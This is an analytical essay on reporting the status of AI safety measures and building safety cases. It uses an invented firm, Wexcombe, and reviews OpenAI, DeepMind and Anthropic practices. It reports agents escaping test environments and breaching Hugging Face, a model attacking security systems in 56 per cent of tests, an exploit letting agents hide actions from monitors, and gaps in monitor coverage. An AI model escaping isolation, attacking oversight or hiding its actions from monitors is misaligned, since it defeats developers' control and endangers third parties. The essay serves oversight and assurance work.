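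On 1 September, OpenAI claimed, based on retrospective tests, that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. On 29 October, it published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which describes replaying the agents' recorded activity with its newer monitors switched on. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, as Business Today reported, and more than 30 hours before the point at which they breached Hugging Face in the real incident.

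Both claims are inferences, because the safeguards were off when the breach happened in July. In a replay, the recorded agents cannot react to the monitor, and an alert prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. The replay also used newer monitors, so it cannot confirm the September claim, which was about the production safeguards of July. The replay is still better evidence than a test on invented transcripts, and 30 hours would have given staff plenty of time to respond.

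OpenAI does have an observed result from a later date. On 20 September its monitors flagged a training run that had gained limited internet access. The alert came within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to 日本時事新聞. This shows that the monitors were operating on that run, but not what they would have done on a cyber evaluation in July.

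Reports of test scores should state the configuration tested for the same reason. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI wrote beside these figures that they describe behaviour without cyber safeguards, "not normal production use". It also stated that Astra's results on a benchmark of software attacks came from Daybreak Blue, its access programme for cyber defenders, not the default configuration. Without those notes, a reader could have assumed that the test figures described the whole production system and that any customer could achieve the benchmark results with Astra.

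### The as-of date

Coverage can fall even when the measure itself doesn't change. Suppose that in November Wexcombe adds 160 cyber evaluations a day, all high-risk and unmonitored. High-risk coverage drops from 60 per cent to 43 per cent (240 of 560), while overall coverage drops only from 95 per cent to 93.5 per cent. If Wexcombe published a report in December using October's figures, it would understate the risk.

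A report's publication date can be a poor guide to the period it covers. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a summary of their review of OpenAI's monitoring. The summary covered the system only as it stood up to 21 July, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring considerably over the next three months.

With all of these details, the entry for Wexcombe's monitor would read:

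> The monitor is partially implemented as of 1 October 2026. It alerts the person on duty to unauthorised actions by W-2's agents but does not block them. Inside Wexcombe it covers 9,500 of 10,000 daily workloads, including 240 of the 400 high-risk ones. It does not cover evaluation runs or customers' agents. The figures come from that day's job records.

### OpenAI's statements from August to November 2026

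OpenAI's posts about monitoring and isolation show how much a status can change in a few months. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Further posts followed on 18 August and 1 September. After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It described the repairs on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment* and its monitoring on 29 October. On 18 November, it gave an overview in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

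The table lists the main status claims. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a model tries tasks and learns from scores. Inference means running a model to produce output. Codex is OpenAI's coding tool. Words in quotation marks are OpenAI's own, and the other entries for 29 October and 18 November paraphrase Diario TI and 日本時事新聞.

| Date (2026) | Status and verb | Measure or activity | Models and workloads |
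|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | In force: "have implemented" | Monitoring for risky actions and misalignment | All uses of Astra as an agent, including training and evaluation |
| 7 August | Being introduced: "are implementing" | Isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access | "Higher-capability models" and associated activities |
| 7 August | Paused: "are pausing" | Internal activities | Astra activities that do not yet meet the stricter controls |
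| 18 August | Required: "is required" | Monitoring | RL training and evaluations with tools, for models of Sol's capability or higher |
| 18 August | Required: "added" a "requirement" | Monitoring | All Astra inference with tools |
| 18 August | Required: "require" | Stronger isolation of each workload | Workloads that run untrusted code, including code written by a model |
| 18 August | In force: "have implemented" | More controls on internet access | Higher-risk and untrusted workloads |
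| 18 August | Intended: "are investing in" | Automated, continuous tests of the isolation | Research environments |
| 18 August | Intended: "aim to" | An alert within 30 minutes | Concerning activity that the monitoring has surfaced |
| 18 August | Paused: "remain paused", "remains on hold" | Research and training | "A significant number" of workloads, and the largest planned RL run |
| 1 September | Being introduced: "are deploying" | Monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions | Astra-class models in production |
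| 1 September | Resumed: "restarted" | Training | The large RL run, from 28 August |
| 1 September | Paused: "hold back" | Training | Some smaller experimental runs |
| 23 October | In force: "strengthened" | Containment, including offline environments | Internal training and evaluation of frontier models |
| 23 October | Resumed: "resumed" | RL training and internal inference | Frontier models, from 1 October |
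| 29 October | In force: monitors | Monitoring | Every RL run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as Astra; most workloads of models above GPT-5.5 Thinking; all internal Codex traffic |
| 29 October | Intended: is working on | An automatic pause if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes | Monitored activity |
| 18 November | In force: monitors | Monitoring | Most internal and external uses of frontier models; all internal use with tools |
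| 18 November | In force: trains offline | Isolation from the internet | Frontier models in the research stage |

"Have implemented" is the strongest wording in the table because it means that a measure is operating, while "require" means only that a rule exists. On 18 August, OpenAI introduced its list of isolation measures by saying it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements, so some workloads may not have met them yet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that safety documentation "should be required", which is weaker than "require" because it recommends a rule without stating that one is in force.

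A company can comply with a requirement by installing the measure or by stopping the activity, and OpenAI did both. Some Astra workloads met the new security standard in August, while others stayed paused until engineers had moved them to better environments. Pausing work protects people, but it can also raise the coverage figure without extending the measure to any new workload. If Wexcombe paused its 160 unmonitored high-risk runs, the monitor would cover all 240 remaining runs, or 100 per cent. A careful writer would report the 160 paused runs alongside the percentage, so that readers know to ask about them when work resumes. OpenAI's phrase "a significant number" does not let readers calculate how much of its research was paused.

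The phrases "are investing in" and "aim to" describe plans rather than protections in place on the date of the post, but later posts can show whether those plans were carried out. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a problem. By late October, its highest-priority alerts generally reached the security and training teams within 15 minutes, according to Diario TI. OpenAI appears to have met its target, provided that it measured both times from the same starting point.

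Progress on automatic pauses is harder to follow. In August, OpenAI expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a critical alert was false. In October, it was working on a safeguard that would make this pause automatic. In November, it reported that it automatically stops a research workload when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This measure covers only one kind of event, so it doesn't show that OpenAI has finished the broader safeguard.

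#### "All", "most" and the models they apply to

OpenAI's posts describe different groups of models. The August requirement covered all RL training and evaluations with tools for models of Sol's capability or higher. In October, OpenAI used "every" only for models at least as capable as Astra, and "most" for the workloads of models above GPT-5.5 Thinking. If OpenAI ranks Sol between those two, a Sol evaluation with tools came under "all" in August and "most" in October. Coverage may not have fallen, because the October group could include workloads without tools, which the August rule never covered. OpenAI would have to give a separate figure for Sol to show whether it fell.

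In its November statement, OpenAI said that it monitors most uses of its frontier models inside and outside the company, and all internal use with tools. Both claims can be true because the second covers only some of the uses counted in the first, but someone who repeats only the second would leave out customers' use.

The October description is more specific about customers. OpenAI's monitoring of outside use applies to models above its critical cyber threshold. It covers requests with tools sent through the Responses API but not through Chat Completions, two of the interfaces that connect customers' software to a model. In the Astra system card, OpenAI had described monitoring all tool use by outside customers. The two descriptions are compatible if customers cannot use Astra with tools through Chat Completions, or if coverage changed after September. Otherwise, the system card's description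 was too broad.

Coverage also varies by hour. Business Today summarised the October post as saying that OpenAI now monitors all frontier RL runs and evaluations, along with internal Codex use. Diario TI adds that only frontier training can trigger alerts to staff at any hour. Alerts about other traffic go out in business hours, except for internal Codex traffic, where they are switched off. If business hours means 40 hours a week, staff can receive alerts about that other traffic for about 24 per cent of the week. For internal Codex use, OpenAI has implemented monitoring of what agents do, but not alerts to staff when something goes wrong.

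Developers can have practical reasons for such gaps. OpenAI attributes the limited hours to false alarms, and in August it estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference it monitors. A developer with a limited budget may do better to monitor its riskiest work thoroughly than to monitor everything badly. Readers can judge that choice only if the developer says which work it does not monitor.

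#### Where isolation ends

The statement "OpenAI trains its frontier models offline" covers only the research stage, in which OpenAI trains and tests a model in closed environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) confirms that OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed training after the September pause. Before releasing the model, OpenAI lets its employees use it for everyday work. At this stage the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, and OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring, according to 日本時事新聞. The same model can therefore be isolated in one configuration and connected in another on the same day, so a safety argument about employees' use cannot rely on the isolation that protects training.

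OpenAI's emergency stop for research has a similar limit. On 9 November the company announced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the service was already running across OpenAI's research infrastructure and that the company was working to reduce the delay to zero. The 35 seconds exclude the time that monitors and staff need to notice a problem and decide what to do, which made up most of the delay on 20 September.

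Control Room also has a backup mode that blocks all model output if the service itself fails. In Raj's account, this mode appears to apply everywhere. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, says that the mode was in force for research on frontier models and would reach other research within days, so it was only partially implemented on the date of the announcement. 日本時事新聞's account of OpenAI's 18 November overview still mentions the mode only for frontier research, so it is unclear whether OpenAI completed the extension on time.

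## Carrying status into the safety argument

Wexcombe could publish an accurate status table and still reach the wrong conclusion if its safety case counted every measure in the table as complete. To avoid this, Wexcombe has to mark the unfinished parts of the argument and recalculate the figures that depend on them.

### Marking unfinished support

Suppose Wexcombe sets a target for the high-risk workloads that its own staff run. An "attempt" here means an instruction to break into another company's systems. It could come from a reckless employee or from text that an attacker has planted on a web page for the agent to read. Wexcombe's first version of the argument is:

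- **Claim: fewer than 1 in 100 attempts succeed.**
  - W-2 declines the instruction because of its refusal training. *Evidence: refusal tests.*
  - The monitor alerts staff, who stop the agent. *Evidence: 60 tests without a failure.*
  - Network isolation blocks the connection. *Evidence: design document.*

Every branch ends in evidence, so the argument looks finished, although network isolation is only a design.

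Safety engineers have several ways to mark such gaps. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents a safety case as a tree. Rectangles called goals contain the claims, and circles called solutions, at the ends of the branches, refer to the evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. A small diamond beneath a goal marks it as undeveloped, meaning that the author has not yet supplied its support. A small triangle marks an element as uninstantiated, meaning that it contains a placeholder still to be filled in.

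The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is an Object Management Group standard that lets software tools store and exchange safety cases. Each claim has a state, which is "asserted" unless the author changes it. A claim that "needs support" is waiting for more argument or evidence. An "assumed" claim is one the author takes to be true and does not plan to support. A "defeated" claim is one that counter-evidence or a counter-argument has overturned.

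Assurance 2.0, a method for building and reviewing safety cases, records doubts as defeaters. A defeater is a reason why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong, and the author or a reviewer attaches it to that claim or step. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) calls the method's goal indefeasible confidence, which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

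| Mark | Source | Meaning | Example from Wexcombe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeveloped | GSN | The author has not yet supplied the support | "Staff stop the agent in time" |
| Uninstantiated | GSN | A placeholder remains | "Isolation will block addresses outside [approved list]" |
| Needs support | SACM | More argument or evidence is due | "Isolation will work as designed" |
| Assumed | SACM | The author offers no support | "No employee will disable the monitor on purpose" |
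| Defeated | SACM | Counter-evidence has overturned the claim | "The monitor covers all high-risk workloads" |
| Open defeater | Assurance 2.0 | Nobody has answered a recorded doubt | "The monitor may miss disguised attacks" |

A writer who uses these marks can still mislead readers about implementation status. Suppose Wexcombe keeps the sentence "Network isolation blocks the connection" and marks it as needing support. A reader would think the isolation exists and the evidence for it is late. The sentence is false on 1 October, so its accurate state is "defeated". Wexcombe should change "blocks" to "will block" and then mark the new claim as needing support.

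The GSN marks show the state of the argument, not whether the measure has been implemented. Engineers could argue thoroughly from the design that isolation would stop every unapproved connection, and the goal would then need no diamond even if nobody had built the isolation. The goal for a monitor that runs everywhere would need a diamond if nobody had yet written the argument for it. The evidence circles don't show implementation status either. A solution is a reference to data or results, as Feakins and colleagues explain, and it looks the same whether the results come from a design review, a prototype or a running system. The claim itself therefore needs a status label as well as any GSN mark.

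Wexcombe's redrawn argument combines the two:

- **Claim: fewer than 1 in 100 attempts will succeed once network isolation is operating.** *Needs support. Wexcombe makes no such claim for 1 October 2026.*
  - W-2 declines the instruction because of its refusal training. *Implemented. Evidence: refusal tests on W-2.*
  - The monitor alerts staff in 240 of the 400 daily high-risk workloads. *Partially implemented. Evidence: 60 tests on coding agents. Open defeater: the other 160 workloads have no monitor.*
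  - Staff stop the agent in time after an alert. *Undeveloped. The 60 tests measured only detection.*
  - Network isolation will block connections to addresses outside [approved list]. *Planned for March 2027. Needs support. Uninstantiated, because there is no list yet.*

The monitor's branch is now two claims, one about the alert and one about the staff's response. The top claim has also changed, because marks on the lower claims do not automatically appear on the claims above them. A board member who read only the top line of the first version would never see those marks.

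Wexcombe could deal with the open defeater by extending the monitor to the 160 evaluation runs, showing that those runs have no route to other companies' systems, or narrowing the top claim to coding jobs. It could also accept the gap as a residual doubt. For a safety-critical system, Barrett and colleagues would allow this only if someone has assessed the risk, communicated it and accepted it.

### Working the numbers

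To see how much the status labels matter, suppose that refusal training stops 90 per cent of attempts. Where the monitor runs, staff stop 80 per cent of the rest. (The monitor may detect more than that, but staff do not answer every alert in time.) Isolation would stop 90 per cent of what remains. If Wexcombe counts all three measures as complete, the share of attempts that succeed is:

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent

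On 1 October, isolation stops nothing and the monitor covers 60 per cent of high-risk workloads. The monitor therefore stops 0.60 × 0.80 = 48 per cent of the attempts that get past training, and the other 52 per cent succeed:

0.10 × (1 − 0.60 × 0.80) = 0.052, or 5.2 per cent

This is 26 times the first figure. Wexcombe would meet its 1 per cent target on paper but exceed it by a factor of five in practice.

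The 5.2 per cent figure applies if attempts are spread evenly, but an attacker could target only the unmonitored evaluation runs. Refusal training would then be the only protection, and 10 per cent of attempts would succeed.

| Situation | Calculation | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| All three measures complete | 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 | 0.2% |
| Today, attempts spread evenly | 0.10 × 0.52 | 5.2% |
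| Today, all attempts where the monitor is absent | 0.10 | 10% |
| Monitor extended to all high-risk workloads, no isolation | 0.10 × 0.20 | 2% |
| Isolation added, monitor unchanged, attempts spread evenly | 0.10 × 0.52 × 0.10 | 0.52% |

The last two rows could help the board decide which work to finish first. Extending the monitor would more than halve the risk but would still miss the target. Adding isolation would meet the target if attempts are spread evenly. If every attempt came through an unmonitored workload, 1 per cent would succeed even with isolation, which narrowly misses the target of "fewer than 1 in 100".

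#### When measures fail together

These multiplications are correct only if each rate applies to the attempts that got past the earlier measures. Developers often test each measure on its own set of attempts. If Wexcombe did this, it has to assume that the monitor works as well on attempts that got past the refusal training as on attempts in general. This is the independence assumption, and it fails when the same trick works against both measures.

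Suppose that one attempt in ten is disguised as routine security work. Refusal training stops every undisguised attempt and no disguised ones, so its overall rate is still 90 per cent. The monitor leads staff to stop about 87 per cent of undisguised attempts but only 20 per cent of disguised ones, so its overall rate is still 80 per cent. However, every attempt that gets past the training is disguised, so the rate that matters for the monitor is 20 per cent:

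0.10 × (1 − 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.088, or 8.8 per cent

Extending the monitor to all high-risk workloads would now reduce this figure only to 8 per cent, not the 2 per cent in the table. Isolation is less likely to share this weakness, because it blocks connections by address and does not interpret the instruction. If it still stopped 90 per cent of the remaining attempts, the three complete measures would let through 0.8 per cent, which is four times the original estimate but within the target. In the worst case, every attempt that gets past training also gets past the other two measures, so 10 per cent succeed even when all three are complete.

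How a developer trains a model can also make one measure weaken another. Some monitors read a model's step-by-step reasoning for signs of a harmful plan. If the automated graders that score the model in training can read this reasoning, the model may learn to leave such plans out of it, and the monitor will have less to detect. OpenAI recommends hiding the reasoning from the graders for this reason, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

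An agent could also switch off one measure after getting past another. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood Research found an exploit in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. With such an exploit available, a developer could not treat the test results for the monitor and the test environment as independent and multiply them.

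If Wexcombe has no data on how its measures fail together, it should give a range. For October, the range would run from 5.2 per cent, which assumes that the measures fail independently and attempts are evenly spread, to 10 per cent, which assumes that the monitor contributes nothing. To narrow the range, Wexcombe could collect attempts that got past refusal training and test the monitor on those.

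### Staged and conditional approval

A safety case with unfinished parts can still justify a decision if the decision doesn't depend on those parts. Industries that build dangerous equipment over many years have had to work this way, because they need some assurance of safety before they have anything to test.

British defence projects have commonly issued a safety case in three versions. A preliminary version follows the review of the system's requirements. An interim version follows the initial design and the first tests. An operational version comes just before the system enters service and should contain complete evidence that the system meets its requirements.

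Nuclear operators follow a similar sequence. In a pre-construction safety report, the operator argues from the design that the plant will be safe. Before commissioning and again before operation, later reports add evidence about what the builders installed and how it performed in tests. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation can set hold points, stages that the operator may not pass without the regulator's consent.

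An argument from design is suitable evidence at the early stage because the approval covers only the next step. A convincing pre-construction report can justify pouring concrete, but not loading fuel. Wexcombe's plan for network isolation could likewise justify funding its construction and perhaps a trial on a few machines, but not running 400 high-risk workloads a day as though the isolation were in place.

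Regulators and boards can also give conditional approval. In December 2011, the ONR gave interim acceptance to two reactor designs, the UK EPR with 31 unresolved issues and the AP1000 with 51. The regulator would not permit construction of the parts most important to nuclear safety until these issues were resolved. The EPR received full acceptance a year later, and the AP1000 in 2017. The delay did not expose anyone to a reactor with unresolved issues, because the condition applied before construction.

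The timing of a condition matters as much as its content. "Approved, subject to network isolation" could mean that Wexcombe may start its high-risk workloads only after isolation is running, or that it may start now and must finish the isolation by the end of March. If there are 100 attempts a month, 600 would take place between October and March under the second reading, before isolation was ready. At 5.2 per cent, about 31 would succeed, but a board that relied on the 0.2 per cent figure would expect about one.

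A condition of the first kind has to define completion by evidence the board can check, such as "when isolation is implemented on all high-risk workloads and has blocked a live test on each type." If the condition is only "when the isolation project is finished," the project's manager decides what "finished" means.

OpenAI set a condition of the first kind in August 2026, when it allowed paused workloads to resume only in more secure environments. It moved safety and alignment workloads first. A strict condition may also delay the research needed to make the model safer, and moving this work first reduces that risk.

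### Safety cases for AI systems

#### Sketches that depend on future research

Much of the published work on AI safety cases consists of sketches, which show what an argument could look like without establishing that any particular system is safe. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) argues that a hypothetical agent inside an AI company would not leak sensitive information. The evidence would come from a red team that deliberately builds models to leak data in a test setting. The argument also requires the company's control measures to work at least as well in real use as in the test.

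*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) examines how a developer could argue that a model won't cause a catastrophe by scheming, which means hiding its real aims from its developer while pursuing them. The paper acknowledges that developers have not yet confidently satisfied many of the assumptions behind such arguments, and that doing so will require progress on open research problems.

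In GSN terms, many parts of these sketches are uninstantiated. These gaps are acceptable in a research paper because researchers can use them to see what evidence to look for. But a developer that copies the structure has only the outline of a safety case until it fills every gap with evidence about its own system.

#### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about an existing model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It claimed that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that causing such harm would require two abilities: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. It used test results to argue that Gemini did not have both.

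Barrett and colleagues reviewed the case using Assurance 2.0. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument and some of its own doubts unusually clearly, but found that the case fell well short of what a high-stakes deployment decision would need.

The reviewers found that DeepMind applied its claim to "internal deployment" without specifying which teams would use the model, for what purpose, or how anyone would oversee them. The reviewers could not tell whether the term covered all of Google, with about 185,000 employees, or whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and guardrails. Without these details, a reader cannot tell which measures were part of the system, let alone whether they were implemented.

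One step of the argument depended on a safety measure, DeepMind's default oversight. DeepMind assumed that people under this oversight could not cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI under comparable oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples behind this assumption, and no adequate account of how the oversight operated. They also gave counter-examples from other companies, including the trading firm Knight Capital. In 2012 an erroneous software release there sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The harm required no stealth because ordinary controls failed to catch the mistake.

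The reviewers judged that the stealth test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini was less stealthy than top humans on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that this was also true in real use. The tests were not fully independent of each other, so passing several of them added less evidence than their number suggested.

DeepMind had listed some defeaters and maintained that its conclusion would hold in the near future. The reviewers inferred that it considered the remaining risks acceptable, but it had neither quantified them nor explained why they were acceptable. Listing defeaters is better than omitting them, but a decision-maker also needs to know which ones have been answered.

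The review has limits. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, and one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop Assurance 2.0. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They applied the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if the case was exploratory. DeepMind could have avoided this uncertainty by stating on the first page which decision, if any, the case supported.

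#### Whether a safety case should cover development

Feakins and colleagues argue that the use of safety cases in older industries does not justify using them for AI if developers borrow the name without the methods. In those industries, engineers begin a safety case at the start of development and maintain it until the system is retired. Much of the AI work is instead about whether tests of an existing model have found anything dangerous.

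They compare this with aircraft engines. An engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the evidence. They recommend that AI developers identify hazards early, keep a log of them and record what they did to reduce each one. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

They also object to how some AI safety cases use notation. In one template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting them. Wexcombe's first version had the same fault because it cited 60 detection tests as evidence that staff would stop the agent.

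This criticism fits some of the AI literature better than the rest. Buhl and colleagues write that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and count design, training and fine-tuning as development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl's paper briefly discusses the earlier stages, but think the wider literature covers them too little.

Their worked example shows how hard it is to supply the missing evidence. They draw a GSN argument that a frontier system will not have a catastrophic impact, with branches for controls during development, deployment and later use. The evidence at the end of each branch is published research on various methods and models. This is reasonable for an illustration, but a developer would have to replace each reference with evidence that it had applied the method to its own system.

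Feakins and colleagues also oppose splitting the argument into separate cases, such as one for pretraining (the first and largest phase of a model's training), because decisions at one stage affect risks at another. The staged cases used in defence and nuclear power largely avoid this problem because each version builds on the last. If Wexcombe wrote separate cases for training and release, the release team might never learn that the training case had relied on isolation that was only planned at the time.

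#### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, after two incidents in which its agents escaped their restrictions, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. It called the guidelines an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It was still working on a framework to turn the practices into rules.

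The Indian Express reports that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. They include cleaning up training tasks that reward cheating, having models attack the test environments to find weaknesses, and storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. These measures serve partly to prevent incidents and partly to produce evidence after them.

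IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, describes an OpenAI proposal for several senior managers to review each safety case. The reviewers would include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. The vetoes are not independent checks if all the reviewers read the same document. If that document describes isolation as complete when it is only planned, they could all approve the run by mistake.

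IT之家 also reported that OpenAI had begun implementing the recommendations. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi likewise described the company as "attempting to implement" its proposal. He was unsure it would be enough, but thought full implementation would be far better than current practice.

OpenAI's descriptions became firmer in November. Raj reported that when OpenAI announced its Control Room service on 9 November, it said that every research workload in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. On 18 November, OpenAI wrote that it had "introduced new processes such as safety cases". It also said that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. These reviews resemble the hold points in nuclear licensing, except that OpenAI itself decides whether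 its model may proceed.

OpenAI described safety cases as a "north star" six weeks before it said that an approved case was required. It may have made rapid progress, or it may now use "safety case" for simpler documents than the ones it aspired to. The November statements show that a rule and a process exist, but not how rigorous an approved case is or whether it relies only on measures that are already operating.

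OpenAI's Control Room could help enforce conditions on an approval. Before a model produces output for a research job, the system checks whether the job is still authorised. A developer with such a system could withdraw authorisation whenever a measure named in the safety case stopped working. This would be more reliable than expecting staff to remember the condition, if the system worked. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed independent results on Control Room's performance or figures on how often it has stopped jobs.

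On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a similar condition for the whole industry. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). OpenAI argued that common standards would let a company be cautious without losing ground to its rivals. The threshold would work only if developers agreed on what counts as "in place", because a company that counted planned monitoring could cross it months before one that counted only monitoring in operation.

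## Reporting planned measures and following them to completion

Wexcombe's network isolation will not be in place before March 2027, but the board still needs to follow the work. The label "planned" requires a recorded decision, a responsible person and a target date. Nobody could use those facts alone to judge in April 2027 whether Wexcombe had finished what it promised. A useful entry also states how the company will test for completion, how confident it is of meeting the date, what the work depends on, what protects people in the meantime and how the plan has changed.

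### The federal plan of action and milestones

US federal agencies and their suppliers keep records of this kind in a plan of action and milestones, which tracks each known security weakness until someone fixes it. FedRAMP, the government programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, requires one from every provider. FedRAMP (2021) explains the template column by column. According to FedRAMP's *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)*, the programme has treated its older guidance as legacy content since June 2026, while it moves to new rules, but the template's fields are still a good model.

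The provider starts each row by describing a weakness, including who found it and which machines it affects. Wexcombe's row would begin "W-2's agents can contact any internet address" rather than "Build network isolation". The difference matters at the end of the project, because engineers can finish building a filter while some agents still have a way around it.

The provider then names the person or role responsible for the fix and the resources it needs, with an estimate of staff hours where applicable. It also sets a completion date and at least one dated milestone. It may not alter these entries later, and it records any change to a milestone in a separate column so a reader can compare the original plan with the current one. The exception is the completion date, which the provider may change when a fix depends on an outside vendor or when the government official who authorises the system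 approves a new risk rating.

If a fix depends on a vendor, the provider names the product and asks about progress at least every 30 days. If the risk is high, the provider must also reduce it to moderate within 30 days using compensating controls, which are other measures that lower the risk in the meantime. The weakness still stays on the open list. A weakness that the official has agreed to tolerate also stays there, because accepting a risk doesn't remove it. The provider can close a row after a fix only when it has taken every corrective action and collected evidence, which an outside assessor later verifies.

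The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the US agency for public health insurance, gives its staff examples of good and bad milestones. A bad one is "Ensure vulnerability scanning covers the entire environment", with a single date. The better version has five dated steps, the last of which tests completion by having staff compare a new scan with the updated inventory to check that nothing is missing. If the completion date passes before this step is done, the status changes to "Delayed" and staff must add a justification and a new estimate.

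CMS also limits who can close an entry. A system's security officer closes entries for low and moderate risks, but a separate risk adviser closes those for high and critical risks. If penetration testers (people hired to break into a system) found the weakness, they close the entry after repeating their test.

The federal template has no column for confidence, and Wexcombe should add one. Suppose Wexcombe gives each of four milestones a 90 per cent chance of finishing on time. If these chances are independent, the chance that all four finish on time is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. A board told only that Wexcombe is 90 per cent confident in each step would probably overestimate that chance.

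| Field | Wexcombe's entry for network isolation (invented example, 1 October 2026) |
|---|---|
| Weakness | W-2's agents can contact any internet address |
| Owner | Head of infrastructure |
| Resources | Two engineers for six months |
| Target date | 31 March 2027 |
| Milestones | Approved address list by 30 November; trial on ten machines by 31 January; all high-risk workloads by 15 March; live tests by 31 March |
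| Completion test | On each type of high-risk workload, an agent tries 20 addresses outside the list and every attempt fails |
| Confidence | About 65 per cent for the target date |
| Dependencies | Research teams must list the addresses they need; a supplier must deliver network hardware |
| Interim protection | Refusal training, and the monitor on 240 of 400 daily high-risk workloads; nothing blocks connections |
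| Change history | First entry |

The board can use the interim protection field to judge the effect of a delay. At the success rates estimated earlier for 100 attempts a month, about 4.7 more attempts would succeed for each month of delay, so a slip from March to June would mean about 14 more successful attempts.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published safety goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), where it logs each change with a date. Anthropic moves finished or heavily revised goals to an archive, *Previous goals* (2026), where readers can compare the original wording and target date with the outcome.

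The change history is the roadmap's strongest feature. Anthropic even logged correcting a typing error that had put one deadline on 15 September instead of 30 September. The archived goals also have target dates and rough statements of confidence, such as "moderate" or "high", but none has a named responsible person.

The completion tests vary in quality. For one goal, Anthropic had to write an internal report on how better rules for keeping customers' data could improve its safeguards. It finished the report on 29 March, three days early, and marked the goal "Completed", although the goal did not require any change to the safeguards. In May it decided not to set a follow-up goal because it had already begun a major project on data retention, for which it gave no public deadline.

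The table applies the labels used here to four other goals, based on Anthropic's updates of 19 October 2026. Each goal except the first contained several measures, often with different statuses.

| Goal | Measure | Anthropic's wording | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Automated search for jailbreaks | "Completed" | Prototype, unless Anthropic now runs it routinely |
| Secure environment | Test version of isolated workflows | "broadly achieved" | Prototype |
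| Secure environment | Physical security controls | "did not focus on" | None, because no current plan exists |
| Secure environment | Controls from the inventory | "begun putting them into production" | Partially implemented at most |
| Secure environment | Isolated systems for running models | "plan to deploy" | Planned, but without a date |
| Inference verification | Signing of internal output | "rolled out" | Implemented for internal traffic |
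| Inference verification | Check that output comes from the right model | "prototype" | Prototype |
| Constitution | Current public version | "up to date and public" | Implemented |
| Constitution | Alignment assessments | "reported for all assessed models" | Implemented for those models |
| Constitution | Red-teaming of alignment arguments | "not as extensively as we had intended" | Partially implemented |
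| Constitution | Extra review of training data | "no longer run it routinely" | Retired |

#### Automated red-teaming

In February, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It aimed to do this by 1 January 2027 for jailbreaks that defeat its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. It would judge success by whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the programme's.

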